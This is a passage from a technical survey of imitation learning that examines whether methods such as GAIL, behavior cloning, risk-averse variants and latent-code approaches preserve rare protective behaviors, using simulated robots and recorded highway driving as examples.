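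*BAGAIL* (2024) addresses the same problem by changing the reward. According to the paper, earlier multi-modal methods need roughly equal amounts of data for each mode, and otherwise they collapse or learn only the largest one. Its example modes are driving on the left, keeping to the lane and driving on the right. BAGAIL combines the discriminator's usual judgment with a classification of the mode, so the policy earns a reward only for a realistic run in the correct mode. Before training with this reward, the policy learns by behavior cloning with the mode as an input.

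At the junction, a policy set to pause could cross without pausing and still pass the discriminator, because ordinary crossings look realistic. BAGAIL's reward would reject that run. The cloning stage also helps, because it gives the policy some pauses for the reward to reinforce. *BAGAIL* reports results close to the expert's in each mode and more stable than those of other methods. Like the Reacher rewards, these results measure how well the policy carries out a selected mode, not how often a car would select the rare mode on its own.

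### How many motion clips a simulated character reproduces

Tests in computer animation cover far more behaviors. In *ASE*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated humanoid with a sword and shield to imitate 187 motion clips, about 30 minutes of walking, running and fighting. Their method, adversarial skill embeddings, resembles InfoGAIL with a continuous code, except that the discriminator takes pairs of consecutive states as input. The objective keeps InfoGAIL's reward for a recognizable code and adds a term that requires different codes to lead to different actions.

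To measure coverage, Peng and colleagues generated 1,000 runs with random codes and matched each to the clip it most resembled. With both extra terms, the runs spread over many clips. Without them, a large portion matched a single clip in which the character stands idle. Hausman and colleagues' jumping walker and balancing humanoid also stayed in place after a collapse. Standing still is easy to imitate and hard to fail at, which could explain why it survives regardless of its share of the data. If caution at the junction meant staying put, this kind of collapse would produce too much of it.

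Dou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *C·ASE*, repeated the comparison on the 87 publicly released clips. They count a clip as covered only if it accounts for a set percentage of an even share of the runs, which would be about 115 runs per clip in a sample of 10,000. At a threshold of 10 percent, or about 12 runs, ASE covered 66 percent of the clips. Its coverage fell to 57 percent at a threshold of 20 percent, and to 40 percent at 50 percent. With no threshold, it came close to the paper's new method. ASE therefore produced most of the missing clips occasionally, though Dou and colleagues suspect that some of those matches were due to chance.

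The evaluators' own method, C·ASE, gives the policy and the discriminator a label for the skill to perform. It covered 91 percent of clips at the 10 percent threshold, compared with 71 percent for CALM, another method that learns from whole clips. On a larger set of 265 skills, coverage was 82 percent for C·ASE, 58 percent for CALM and 51 percent for ASE. Part of this advantage comes from the test, because the evaluators chose C·ASE's skill labels at random and so requested each skill about equally often, while ASE received random codes with no assigned meaning.

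C·ASE also changes how often training draws on each skill. The aim is to compensate for difficulty, not rarity. If b_c is the discriminator's average estimate that the policy's attempts at skill c are real, the sampling weight of that skill moves toward

1 − b_c / (sum of b over all skills)

Skills that the policy imitates poorly have a low b_c and so appear more often. In tests without this step, coverage leveled off at a lower value. But with 87 skills, the formula changes the sampling only slightly. A skill whose imitations never fool the discriminator gets a weight of 1, against about 0.989 for an average skill, so training samples it only about 1 percent more often. So small a shift seems unlikely to explain the gain in coverage.

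None of these coverage figures can establish that rare motions are dropped first. They count every clip equally, however much footage it contains, and no comparison relates a clip's share of the data to its chance of being dropped. Even a controller that reproduced uneven data exactly would perform the rarer clips less often than an even share.

Peng and colleagues trained a character on motion clips with no examples of getting up after a fall, but they often started it from random positions, and it learned to get up anyway. When they knocked it down in 500 trials, it recovered every time, in 0.31 seconds on average, though some recoveries involved spins and flips no person would attempt. A protective behavior can thus appear without demonstrations if the simulator creates the situation and the behavior leads back to states like those in the clips. Getting up does this because a standing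 character can resume the recorded motions and earn the discriminator's reward. Pausing at a hedge would earn a similar reward only if the simulator included crossing traffic and a collision left the car in states the driver never visited.

### Cloning from unbalanced recordings

Behavior cloning keeps a learning signal for every recorded pause, so one might expect it to cope with rarity. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, prove that this protection is weaker than it sounds. They treat the demonstrator as following k separate behaviors, each in its own region of states. If ρ_i is the share of state-action pairs that belong to behavior i, the cloning loss is

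L = Σ_i ρ_i · (average KL divergence from behavior i to the policy)

Each behavior therefore counts in proportion to how much data it has, whatever its importance. The theorem works out the consequence for a very simple policy. Suppose both the demonstrator and the imitator choose actions from a bell curve centered on a multiple of the state, θ_i·s for behavior i and θ·s for the imitator. With the states scaled to the same average size in each region, the loss is lowest at

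θ = Σ_i ρ_i θ_i

Suppose s is a scaled measure of speed, and the driver brakes with θ = 6 at a hedge and does not brake at open junctions. If 1 percent of the data comes from hedges, the cloned policy averages the two behaviors and has θ = 0.06 everywhere. As with the drivers who brake on 5 percent of approaches, this leaves almost no braking where it is needed.

The theorem depends on the policy having a single adjustable number. A network that can detect the hedge can learn to act differently there than at open junctions. For such policies, Parekh and colleagues derive a looser result: the average error on behavior i is at most L/ρ_i, where L is the final loss and ρ_i is the behavior's share of the demonstrations. With a final loss of 0.01 nats, the bound is about 0.01 nats for the open junctions but 1 nat for the hedge, which would allow an imitator to pause at only 37 percent of the hedges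 where the driver always pauses. This is a worst case, and it disappears if training brings the loss to zero, but a low overall loss gives little assurance about a rare behavior.

Parekh and colleagues tested the effect with a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. They trained it either on 21 demonstrations for each position or on 9 for one position and 27 for each of the others. In a second task, the arm opened a drawer if a light was on and moved a slider if it was off, with either 15 demonstrations of each or a split of 10 and 20. Success at the underrepresented behavior was significantly lower in all five comparisons, even though the imbalances were only 3:1 and 2:1, much smaller than those in the Reacher experiment.

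In these comparisons, the rarer behavior had both fewer demonstrations and a smaller share of the data, so either could have caused the drop. In a follow-up, Parekh and colleagues repeated the scarce demonstrations until each behavior had an equal share. In four of the five cases, the policy then did about as well as one trained on balanced data, so the small share was apparently the main problem in those cases. The exception was the block on the right, where a switch often obstructed the arm. The robot seems to have needed more varied examples there, and repeating the same nine led to overfitting.

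### Choosing the weights

Equal weighting is based on the assumption that all behaviors are equally hard to learn. Another approach adjusts the weights during training, giving more weight to the behavior with the largest gap between its current loss and a reference loss. Re-Mix, an existing method, does this using the loss of a policy trained on the original unbalanced data as the reference. That policy learns rare behaviors badly, and the new policy can improve on it easily or not at all, depending on how hard the behavior is. In the drawer-and-slider task, Re-Mix made the policy much better at the rarer behavior, moving the slider, and somewhat worse at opening the drawer.

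Re-Mix hurt performance when the minority demonstrations were poor. Parekh and colleagues mixed 100 good demonstrations of picking up the block with 50 bad ones, and success fell for all three positions. In a similar mixture of 60 good and 30 bad demonstrations, Re-Mix gave the bad ones 53 percent of the weight, although they made up only a third of the data.

To remedy this, Parekh and colleagues propose estimating the lowest loss achievable for each behavior and using that as its reference. For each behavior in turn, the algorithm takes a training step on the weighted data, checks how the step changed the loss on that behavior, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The goal is a final policy that is equally close to its best possible performance on every behavior. This method gave the bad demonstrations only 6 percent of the weight. When all the demonstrations were good but unevenly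 distributed, it succeeded significantly more often than ordinary cloning at every behavior in both tasks. With the mixed data, its advantage was significant for picking up blocks but not for the drawer and slider.

Distinguishing a rare skill from a rare mistake is critical for caution, and a hesitant crossing could be taken for either. It is slower than the others and serves no visible purpose on most trips. Parekh and colleagues cite rare encounters with hidden or jaywalking pedestrians as a reason to care about imbalance, but they did not test any protective behavior. Their method also requires data already divided into behaviors, so, like the labels in Ess-InfoGAIL, it depends on someone noticing the pauses.

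Reweighting also affects rare situations and rare choices differently. At a junction hidden by a hedge, the right action is to pause however much weight the junction receives, and extra weight makes the policy more likely to learn to do so. The assumption that each behavior has its own states covers only cases like this. If the driver instead pauses on 1 percent of trips through the same open junction, giving pauses and ordinary crossings equal total weight teaches a cloned policy to pause half the time.

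Reweighting the demonstrations could help GAIL keep the pauses it still produces early in training, but it does little to restore pauses it has lost. Giving the pauses half of the total weight raises the Jensen–Shannon divergence for a policy that never pauses from 0.0035 to 0.216 nats, a sixtyfold increase. But for a policy that pauses on one trip in a million, the correction rises only from 0.0000085 to 0.000013, because it still depends on how often the policy itself pauses. The corresponding correction in cloning rises from 0.01 to 0.5.

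A separate code for pausing would avoid the trade-off between learning the behavior and keeping its frequency. The policy could train on equal numbers of pauses and ordinary crossings, then receive the pausing code on only 1 percent of trips. Counting pauses in a labeled random sample of trips would give an estimate of that rate, but the balanced labels that worked so well for Ess-InfoGAIL can't be used to estimate it.

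## Worst-case outcomes of imitators in simulated control tasks

The methods that best preserved rare behaviors relied on someone noticing those behaviors first. An evaluator who doesn't know which precautions matter can instead measure what went wrong in every run, such as delay or damage, and compare the imitator's worst runs with the demonstrator's. If a precaution prevented rare accidents, an imitator that lost it should do worse in this comparison.

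### How an average hides a lost precaution

Suppose the driver makes 1,000 trips. Twenty of them pass the hedge that hides the crossing road, and the driver pauses there for two seconds each time. The imitator makes the same trips but never pauses. On 19 of the 20 trips past the hedge nothing happens, but on the other it brakes hard for a crossing car and loses 40 seconds. Both lose 40 seconds in total, so their average delay is the same.

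Two measures from finance describe the bad end of such a distribution. Value-at-risk (VaR) at the 90 percent level is the smallest cost that at least 90 percent of runs do not exceed. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at that level is the average cost of the worst 10 percent of runs. For a random cost Z and a level α, it equals

CVaR_α(Z) = min over ν:  ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] / (1 − α)

and the minimum occurs when ν is the VaR. The example gives these values:

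| Delay in seconds | Driver | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| CVaR, 90 percent level | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| VaR, 99 percent level | 2 | 0 |
| CVaR, 99 percent level | 2 | 4 |
| CVaR, 99.9 percent level | 2 | 40 |

CVaR at the 90 percent level is no better than the average at revealing the lost precaution, because all the delay falls within the worst tenth of trips. VaR at the 99 percent level even makes the imitator look better. Only CVaR at a level that matches the rarity of the accident shows the full difference.

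A collision would add far more than 40 seconds and raise the average, but only if the test included one. A test of 50 trips has a 95 percent chance of missing an event that happens once in 1,000 trips.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured a similar gap in reinforcement learning without imitation. On a simulated navigation task with a cost limit of 25 per run, their policies averaged a cost of 20, but the worst tenth of runs averaged 204. Costs in this task can't be negative, so the worst tenth can average at most ten times the overall mean, which means almost all the cost came from those runs.

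### GAIL's worst runs

*RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) compared the worst runs of GAIL and its demonstrators on five simulated tasks. In one, a robot arm reached for a target, and in the others, legged robots ran, hopped or walked. The demonstrators were the trained policies from Ho and Ermon's experiments, and GAIL received between 18 and 240 of their trajectories per task. Three of the tasks used 25 trajectories, which would probably not include a behavior that occurs on 1 percent of runs.

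The table shows CVaR at the 90 percent level. Cost is the task's own reward with the sign reversed, so lower is better. The last column is for RAIL, the modified method described below.

| Task | Expert trajectories | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 18 | 6.34 | 13.25 | 9.41 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 |
| Hopper | 25 | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 |
| Walker | 25 | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 |
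| Humanoid | 240 | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 |

GAIL's worst runs were worse than the expert's on four tasks and better on Walker. Each figure is an average of about the worst five of 50 runs. On Walker, the expert's VaR was −5,403 but its CVaR was only −2,311, about what one would expect if three of the 50 runs ended in an early fall with a score near zero. The same calculation gives about two falls for GAIL, so its apparent advantage could be due to a single fall.

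The Humanoid result is harder to attribute to chance. At least one GAIL run in ten scored 2,641 or less, while the corresponding threshold for the expert was 9,840. Histograms of 250 runs also showed a heavier tail for GAIL than for the expert on Humanoid and Hopper. However, GAIL's low scores on Humanoid were too frequent to count as rare failures.

On Reacher, GAIL's CVaR was twice the expert's, yet a histogram of 250 runs had no heavy tail. If costs are normally distributed, CVaR at the 90 percent level is the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations, so an arm that is slightly less accurate on every reach also has a higher CVaR.

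### Penalizing the worst runs

To improve the worst runs, Santara and colleagues developed risk-averse imitation learning, or RAIL (a driving method in the next section has the same acronym). It adds a CVaR term to GAIL's objective:

min over π, max over D:  (GAIL's objective) + λ_CVaR · CVaR_0.9(C_D)

C_D is the total cost of one of the policy's runs, calculated from the discriminator's output. It is high when the run looks unlike the demonstrator's. In each round, the algorithm calculates C_D for every run and gives extra weight to runs whose cost exceeds a threshold ν, which it adjusts toward the VaR. Santara and colleagues set λ_CVaR between 0.25 and 0.75. If both parts of the objective use the same cost and λ_CVaR is 0.5, each unit of cost above ν counts six times as much as a unit below it.

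RAIL had a lower CVaR than GAIL on all five tasks. It also had a lower CVaR than the expert on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, though only by 1 percent on Humanoid. Improving on the expert goes beyond pure imitation, since a perfect copy would fall as often as the expert does. Santara and colleagues wanted to reduce tail risk whatever the expert's own attitude to risk. The term they added has a similar purpose to the collision penalty that Li and colleagues combined with imitation, except that the discriminator sets the cost.

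In the junction example, RAIL should help when the situation is rare, but not when the driver's choice is rare. If the policy drives past the hedge without pausing, D is near zero there, the run falls in the worst tenth, and the correction becomes stronger. But if the driver pauses on 1 percent of trips through an open junction and the policy never does, the discriminator scores all of the policy's runs alike, so there is no tail for RAIL to penalize.

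A tail penalty based on a poorly chosen cost function could even remove caution. In the delay example, the driver's 20 slowest trips are the ones with pauses. In a simulator without crossing traffic, the easiest way to lower the CVaR of delay would be to stop pausing.

### Matching the expert's own risk

Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, object that RAIL compares the imitator's worst runs with the expert's average behavior, so its objective does not include the expert's own risk. Using the same GAIL code, they also did not see worst-case results as poor as those RAIL was meant to fix. They find this unsurprising because the original tasks were deterministic, which left the policy as the only source of randomness. Before testing RAIL, they corrected what looked like an error in one of its published gradients.

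Risk-sensitive GAIL searches for the policy with the lowest average cost among those whose CVaR is no higher than the expert's. The expert's cost function is unknown, so the method uses the discriminator in its place. The objective compares the imitator and the expert on average cost plus λ times CVaR, with λ chosen by grid search.

Lacotte and colleagues also prove that matching occupancy measures is not enough to match risk. They compare occupancy measures using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If this distance can be as large as δ, the CVaRs over the worst fraction α of runs can differ by δ/α or more. For the worst tenth of runs, that is at least ten times the distance between the occupancy measures.

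The researchers added noise to four tasks to make risk meaningful. In CartPole, for example, where a cart balances a pole, one of the two pushes sometimes had a random strength. Every imitator received 100 expert trajectories. The table gives CVaR over the worst 30 percent of runs, averaged over ten training seeds and the last 100 policies from each. Lower values are again better.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | Risk-sensitive GAIL |
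|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | −294 | −109 | −163 | −208 |
| Pendulum | 401 | 1,495 | 1,527 | 1,419 |
| Hopper | −5,590 | −4,913 | −5,141 | −5,202 |
| Walker | −6,440 | −5,341 | −6,012 | −6,111 |

With noise, GAIL's worst runs scored lower than the expert's on every task. The average understated this gap most on CartPole, where GAIL earned 89 percent of the expert's score on average but only 37 percent on the worst runs. On Hopper, GAIL fell short by 11 percent on average and 12 percent on the worst runs, and on Walker by 14 and 17 percent. A policy that was somewhat weaker on all its runs would produce figures similar to those for Hopper and Walker.

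Risk-sensitive GAIL had a better CVaR than RAIL on all four tasks, but the confidence intervals overlapped on Pendulum, Hopper and Walker. The best ten of the last 100 policies matched the expert's CVaR on Hopper and Walker, but picking them out requires the true cost, which an imitator normally doesn't have.

To add noise in Hopper and Walker, Lacotte and colleagues multiplied the cost by a random factor that was larger in regions the expert seldom visited, which they interpreted as regions the expert considers risky. In Hopper, the factor was about three times as large for a region with 1 percent of the expert's data as for one with half of it. This assumption makes sense for an expert who avoids danger, but a driver's rare protective pause would count as one of the riskiest things the driver does.

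### More recent work on risk in imitation

Some precautions, like the driver's two-second wait, depend on what has already happened in a run. Suppose a driver crosses two identical junctions on every trip, hurries at one chosen at random, and takes extra care at the other. An imitator that acts only on the current state and matches the driver's state-action pairs hurries at each junction with probability 1/2. The driver and the imitator both average one hurried crossing per trip, but the imitator hurries at both junctions on a quarter of trips, which the driver never does.

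Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, study this limitation and propose matching the expert's whole distribution of total reward, since CVaR at a single level captures only a small part of it. They prove that a policy can match it exactly if the policy also receives the reward collected so far. In small random problems with 10,000 demonstrations, cloning with this extra input came within a Wasserstein distance of 0.005 of the expert's distribution, while ordinary cloning remained at about 0.07. When the expert acted only on the current state, ordinary cloning did slightly better. The method requires knowing the expert's reward, and Lazzati and Metelli did not test GAIL.

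Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used demonstrations from deliberately cautious experts. Simulated robots had a 10 percent chance of a large penalty whenever they ran too fast or leaned too far, and the experts learned to reduce CVaR, the average loss in the worst cases. From ten demonstrations, behavior cloning earned 80 percent of the expert's average reward on HalfCheetah and 39 percent on Hopper. The paper's own method, which learns a distribution of rewards and then trains a risk-averse policy, earned 98 and 99 percent. But the researchers chose the risk measure themselves, so not all of the policy's caution came from the demonstrations. These scores are also averages, and the experts were cautious throughout rather than only occasionally. The researchers left out GAIL because it has to interact with the environment during training.

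Other recent methods also control tail risk separately from imitation. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) penalizes the policy only when it violates a CVaR limit. *DRIFT* (2026), which generates simulated traffic, supplements a discriminator with feedback about rare safety-critical situations. *SafeMIL* (2025), which learns partly from examples of undesirable behavior, measures CVaR of cost at four levels, down to the worst 10 percent, and reports lower values than the methods it was compared with.

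Adding such a term does not guarantee a safe tail. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stronger constraint on a hazardous navigation task. As the penalties increased, the reward fell toward zero, while the average cost of the worst tenth of runs stayed above about 130, more than five times the limit. They controlled the tail only on locomotion tasks, where the policies could often complete a run safely and with a high reward.

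### Telling a lost precaution from clumsiness

None of these results establishes that an imitator lost a precaution. Santara and colleagues used expert controllers that were trained to score well and had no deliberate hesitation to lose. Lacotte and colleagues trained their CartPole and Pendulum experts to reduce CVaR, but did not measure which protective actions the imitators failed to copy. A heavy tail can also arise when small errors build up into a fall. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) notes that this compounding error may be large on rare events.

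To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to record the precaution as well as the cost. The average harm per trip past the hedge is

harm = q · h_pause + (1 − q) · h_go

where q is the share of trips with a pause, and h_pause and h_go are the average harm with and without one. An imitator that has lost the precaution has a lower q than the driver. A clumsy imitator can have the same q but more harm in either case, for example because it pauses too far back to see past the hedge.

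In a simulator, the evaluator can start the demonstrator and the imitator from the same states and count how often each one pauses. The evaluator can then rerun the imitator's worst trips from just before the hedge, with the same traffic but a forced pause. If this prevents the collision, the missing pause was responsible; otherwise, some other part of the imitator's driving is at fault.

If a driver pauses only rarely at a junction, rerunning the imitator's trip with a pause added shows what the pause would have prevented, but not whether the imitator has lost the behavior, because the driver might not have paused on that trip either. To test for that loss, the evaluator has to compare how often the driver and the imitator pause over several hundred approaches to the same junction.

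## Models of human drivers

Most of the demonstrators discussed so far were programs, which, unlike people, seldom hesitate unless someone designs them to. In traffic, an evaluator can measure part of human drivers' caution by hard braking, following distance or time to collision.

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues compared more than 50 design choices in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), training over 500,000 agents. For two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated five-fingered hand, they had demonstrations from both a person and a trained program, and the best settings differed between the two sources. The best reward was the discriminator's log-odds, which corresponds to reverse KL, for the program's demonstrations and GAIL's −log(1 − D) for the person's. The person's demonstrations also worked best with a smaller discriminator, a lower learning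 rate and more regularization, which suggests that a discriminator overfits more easily to a person's quirks. Orsini and colleagues conclude that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, though they caution against generalizing from two tasks.

One difference Orsini and colleagues point to is that people sit idle while they think. In those states, idling is much more likely than the useful action. If a person thinks for two seconds and the simulator records ten steps a second, 19 of the 20 recorded actions are "do nothing". A policy that always takes the most probable action then never moves. At the junction, the decision to stop is rare, but once the car has stopped, waiting is the common action at every step. An imitator could therefore fail to stop, or stop and never leave. Orsini and colleagues scored their agents by task reward, so their results don't measure how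 much of the person's hesitation the agents kept.

### Hard braking on a recorded highway

Kuefler and colleagues used public recordings of traffic on two California highways, US 101 in Los Angeles and Interstate 80 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Each dataset covers 45 minutes of driving at ten frames a second, on a stretch of 500 to 640 meters, in conditions from free-flowing to fully congested.

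Their policies received 51 numbers at each step. These included the car's speed and position in its lane, and the distance and closing speed of objects detected by 20 simulated laser beams. The policies output a normal distribution over acceleration and another over turn rate. They trained four networks, two with GAIL and two with behavior cloning. One network in each pair was recurrent, so it retained information from earlier observations.

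In each test, a model controlled one car in a recorded scene for ten seconds. Each model drove 1,000 scenes 20 times. The metrics were lane changes, collisions, time spent more than a meter outside the road, and braking harder than 3 meters per second squared.

The GAIL policies did better than the cloned ones overall, and they kept the car on the road for long stretches where the cloned policies did not. The recurrent GAIL policy came closest to the human drivers on all of these measures except hard braking, because it rarely took extreme actions. It still did well when Kuefler and colleagues used KL divergence to compare its whole distribution of accelerations with the human one. A policy can evidently match this distribution well overall but match it poorly for hard braking, which matters most in an emergency.

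The recurrent GAIL policy rarely braked hard, which is the closest the driving literature comes to a measured loss of a rare protective action, but this result has more than one possible explanation. The policy may have braked too gently in emergencies, or it may have met fewer emergencies, for example because it kept a steadier distance. Kuefler and colleagues did not compare braking in matched situations, which would have separated these explanations. Their simplest baseline, which drew every action from one fixed bell curve, never braked hard and collided often. The recurrent GAIL policy had few collisions, so its lack of hard braking did not cause an obvious rise in crashes.

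The collision counts are hard to interpret because the simulator could both add and hide collisions. The surrounding cars replayed their recorded paths, so they did not react properly when the imitator drove differently from the person it had replaced. This inflated the number of collisions. A rule-based controller that should never collide did so about as often as the recurrent GAIL policy. The other cars also had emergency braking, which took over when they were about to hit the imitator from behind. If the imitator cut into a gap that was too small, the car behind could brake and prevent the crash, and the collision rate would not reflect the imitator's lack of caution. The emergency braking did not prevent the imitator from running into the car ahead.

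Because each simulation ended at a collision, some of the GAIL policy's safety may come from the bias toward longer runs that Kostrikov and colleagues described, rather than from copying human caution.

### Many imitators on one road

A simulator for testing driverless cars needs more than one artificial driver. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe et al., 2020) reviews a Stanford University group's experiments with imitators controlling many cars at once. A policy trained as the only imitator on the road got worse rapidly as it took over more cars, because small errors by one car disturbed its neighbors. The group's solution, PS-GAIL, trains a single shared policy for all the cars and adds ten at a time until it controls 100. Its performance declined much more slowly as the number of cars it controlled increased.

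Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019) show in *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* that when drivers differ, a shared policy learns an average of their behavior. This can eliminate consistently cautious drivers. Suppose one driver in 20 always leaves a long gap and the others never do. A shared policy that can't tell which driver it is replacing may leave a long gap 5 percent of the time in every car. Long gaps would then be as common overall as in the human data, but no car would leave them reliably. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not capture different types of driver.

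With 100 imitators, hard braking became too frequent instead of too rare. PS-GAIL still produced too many collisions, departures from the road and hard brakes, so the 2019 paper added penalties for all three. The method is called reward augmented imitation learning, or RAIL, and has no connection with the risk-averse method of the same name. In its simplest form, the penalty at each step is:

- R if the car is in a collision
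- R if it is more than 0.1 meters off the road
- R/2 if it brakes harder than 3 meters per second squared

If several conditions hold at once, only the largest penalty counts. A smoother version raises the braking penalty gradually as deceleration goes from 2 to 3 meters per second squared, and the road-edge penalty over the last half meter before the edge. After trying values up to 5,000, the researchers set R to 2,000 for the simple version and 1,000 for the smooth one.

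The RAIL experiments used the first 15 minutes of the US 101 recordings for training and the other 30 for testing, with 100 imitators driving for 20 seconds. RAIL reduced all three penalized events compared with PS-GAIL. It also came closer to human drivers on measures it did not penalize, such as the average number of lane changes, the average time gap to the car ahead and the distribution of speeds.

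### What a braking penalty does to protection

Hard braking can be a symptom of bad driving or the action that prevents a crash. Kuefler and colleagues used the hard-brake rate as an indicator of dangerous situations, but they also gave hard braking as an example of a mildly undesirable action that a good policy should accept to avoid something worse.

In the 2019 paper's theory, a penalty strong enough to act as an absolute ban drives the policy's probability of any banned action to zero, and training can't recover that part of the demonstrations. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call this truncation. They consider it harmless in normal cases because demonstrators don't do the banned things, such as driving off the road. But people do brake hard, so the penalty on hard braking works against imitation.

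A finite penalty discourages hard braking without forbidding it, but RAIL's penalties are large. According to the 2020 overview by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, PS-GAIL rescales the discriminator's rewards to a standard deviation of 1. If RAIL adds its penalty after that step, the simple version subtracts 1,000 for a tenth of a second of hard braking. A 20-second run has only 200 steps, so the reward for resembling a human driver could hardly offset that penalty.

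The ranking of the penalties can also reverse when they are summed over time. At any one step, the penalty is R for a collision and R/2 for hard braking. But a car traveling at 54 kilometers per hour needs 2.5 seconds, or 25 steps, to stop at 6 meters per second squared. The braking penalties then total 12.5R, compared with R for a collision that lasts one step. A policy that minimized these penalties alone would prefer the brief collision. The discriminator's reward should discourage this, since people rarely collide, and RAIL did reduce collisions in practice.

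There is also a good argument that the penalty creates caution. From the same speed, a car that brakes at 2 meters per second squared needs 56 meters to stop, compared with 19 meters at 6. A policy can avoid the penalty by leaving more room and slowing down sooner, as a careful driver does. The improved time gaps under RAIL are compatible with this, though they moved toward the human average and not necessarily beyond it. But when another car suddenly cuts in 20 meters ahead, anticipation doesn't help and only hard braking prevents the collision. A policy trained to avoid hard braking is worst prepared for this case. A test would have to create such cut-ins and compare the imitator's response with a person's. A lower overall rate of hard braking is an improvement only if the imitator had been braking hard more often than people do.

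### Inferring a driver's style from the preceding seconds

Some caution is a lasting trait of the driver. InfoGAIL can represent such a trait with a latent code, but it draws the code at random at the start of each run. If a simulated driver takes over from a recorded one, its driving style may therefore be unrelated to how the car was moving a moment earlier.

Kuefler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning*, infer the code from the burn-in, the recorded driving just before the policy takes over. A network predicts a style from each state-action pair in the burn-in, and the most frequent prediction becomes the code. The policy then continues the drive with that code. Their method, Burn-InfoGAIL, trains the policy to resemble the demonstrators, to drive so that the network can still recognize the code, and to use all the codes equally often overall.

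The last aim keeps the network from always choosing the same code. Without it, the network could get a perfect score that way, because it is tested on recognizing codes that it chose itself. When Kuefler and Kochenderfer gave this aim no weight, the network collapsed in this way, reaching 100 percent accuracy with codes that contained no information about style.

The demonstrators in this experiment were four versions of a rule-based controller (aggressive, passive, speeding and tailgating) on an oval track, not human drivers. The passive drivers drove slowly, accelerated gently and kept long gaps. The training set had 960 demonstrations of five seconds each. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the agreement between inferred and true styles was 0.38 for Burn-InfoGAIL and 0.16 for InfoGAIL. A classifier trained with the correct labels reached 0.95, so the five-second demonstrations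 contained much more information about style than Burn-InfoGAIL extracted.

The researchers then let each policy drive for 30 seconds and did not stop the run after a collision. The table gives the share of time spent in each kind of trouble. The cloned policy also inferred a code from the burn-in.

| Method | In a collision | Off the road | In reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn-InfoGAIL | 6.1% | 7.4% | 0% |
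| InfoGAIL | 9.9% | 3.3% | 12.6% |
| GAIL | 5.9% | 16.5% | 17.7% |
| Cloned policy with a code | 2.1% | 75.6% | 0% |

Burn-InfoGAIL spent less time in collisions than InfoGAIL but slightly more than plain GAIL, which had no latent code. Capturing driving style better therefore did not clearly reduce collisions. The cloned policy spent the least time in collisions, but it was off the road three quarters of the time. Because a run continued after a crash, one long collision could count as much as many short ones.

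The results for driving style are more encouraging. Plain GAIL kept a driver's speed for about ten seconds and then drifted toward an average driver. Burn-InfoGAIL stayed closest to the demonstrator over the full 30 seconds. When Kuefler and Kochenderfer set the code by hand, one value produced slow driving with few lane changes, much like the passive controller. A steady, common form of caution therefore survived, at least in part. They did not test a rare form, and equally frequent codes would be as poorly suited to it as they are in InfoGAIL. They leave uneven mixtures of drivers to future work.

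### Codes that record what other road users did

Burn-InfoGAIL infers its code from the past. Other methods use the entire recorded trip, including what happens later, which gives them a richer description of the driver. In *Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2023), Igl, Shah and colleagues, most of whom worked at the driverless car company Waymo, found a serious problem with this approach.

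In their example, a car reaches a traffic light that is red half the time, and the driver always obeys it. An encoder that sees the whole trip can record "stopped" or "went" in the code. A policy that follows the code and ignores the light will then reproduce every training trip perfectly. But in simulation there is no recorded trip to encode, so the simulator draws a code at random. Half the time the code contradicts the light, and the car either runs a red light or stays stopped at a green one.

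The proportions of stopping and going are still right, so an evaluator who only counts stops will find nothing wrong. The same mistake is far worse when the danger is rare. Suppose another car crosses the driver's path on 1 percent of trips, and the driver brakes only on those trips. Over 10,000 trips, the imitator meets about 100 crossing cars and draws the code for braking about 100 times, but both happen on the same trip only about once. The imitator therefore brakes needlessly on about 99 trips and fails to brake for about 99 of the 100 crossing cars.

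Igl and colleagues state the problem as a theorem. If the code contains information about the action that the driver got from the surroundings, and the policy relies on it, then

H(imitator's action | state) > H(driver's action | state)

where H is entropy. The imitator's actions depend less on the surroundings than the driver's did. For a driver who ignores the light 1 percent of the time, the entropy on the right is 0.056 nats. For the imitator that follows a random code, the one on the left is 0.693 nats, as high as if it tossed a coin.

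A good code records only the driver's own choices. In the traffic-light example, it could record whether the driver was paying attention, and the policy would use the light to determine what an attentive driver should do. Rare choices, such as a pause for no visible reason, belong in the code, while responses to rare situations, such as braking for a crossing car, have to come from the policy's view of the road.

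Wang and colleagues also used an encoder that reads a whole demonstration, but they avoided the problem because nothing unpredictable happened around their simulated robots. Burn-InfoGAIL avoids part of it by using the preceding seconds of driving, which don't show when a light will change. Those seconds can still be misleading, though, because any driver stuck behind a truck looks passive.

### Training with codes that don't fit the scene

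The remedy is called robust type conditioning, or RTC. "Type" is the researchers' word for the code. Each round of training works as follows:

1. For part of a batch of recorded trips, encode each trip, run the policy with that code, and train it both to reproduce the trip and to fool the discriminator.
2. For the rest, draw the codes at random, as in real use, and train the policy only to fool the discriminator.
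3. Adjust the distribution of random codes to match the codes the encoder produces, with a penalty on how much information they contain.

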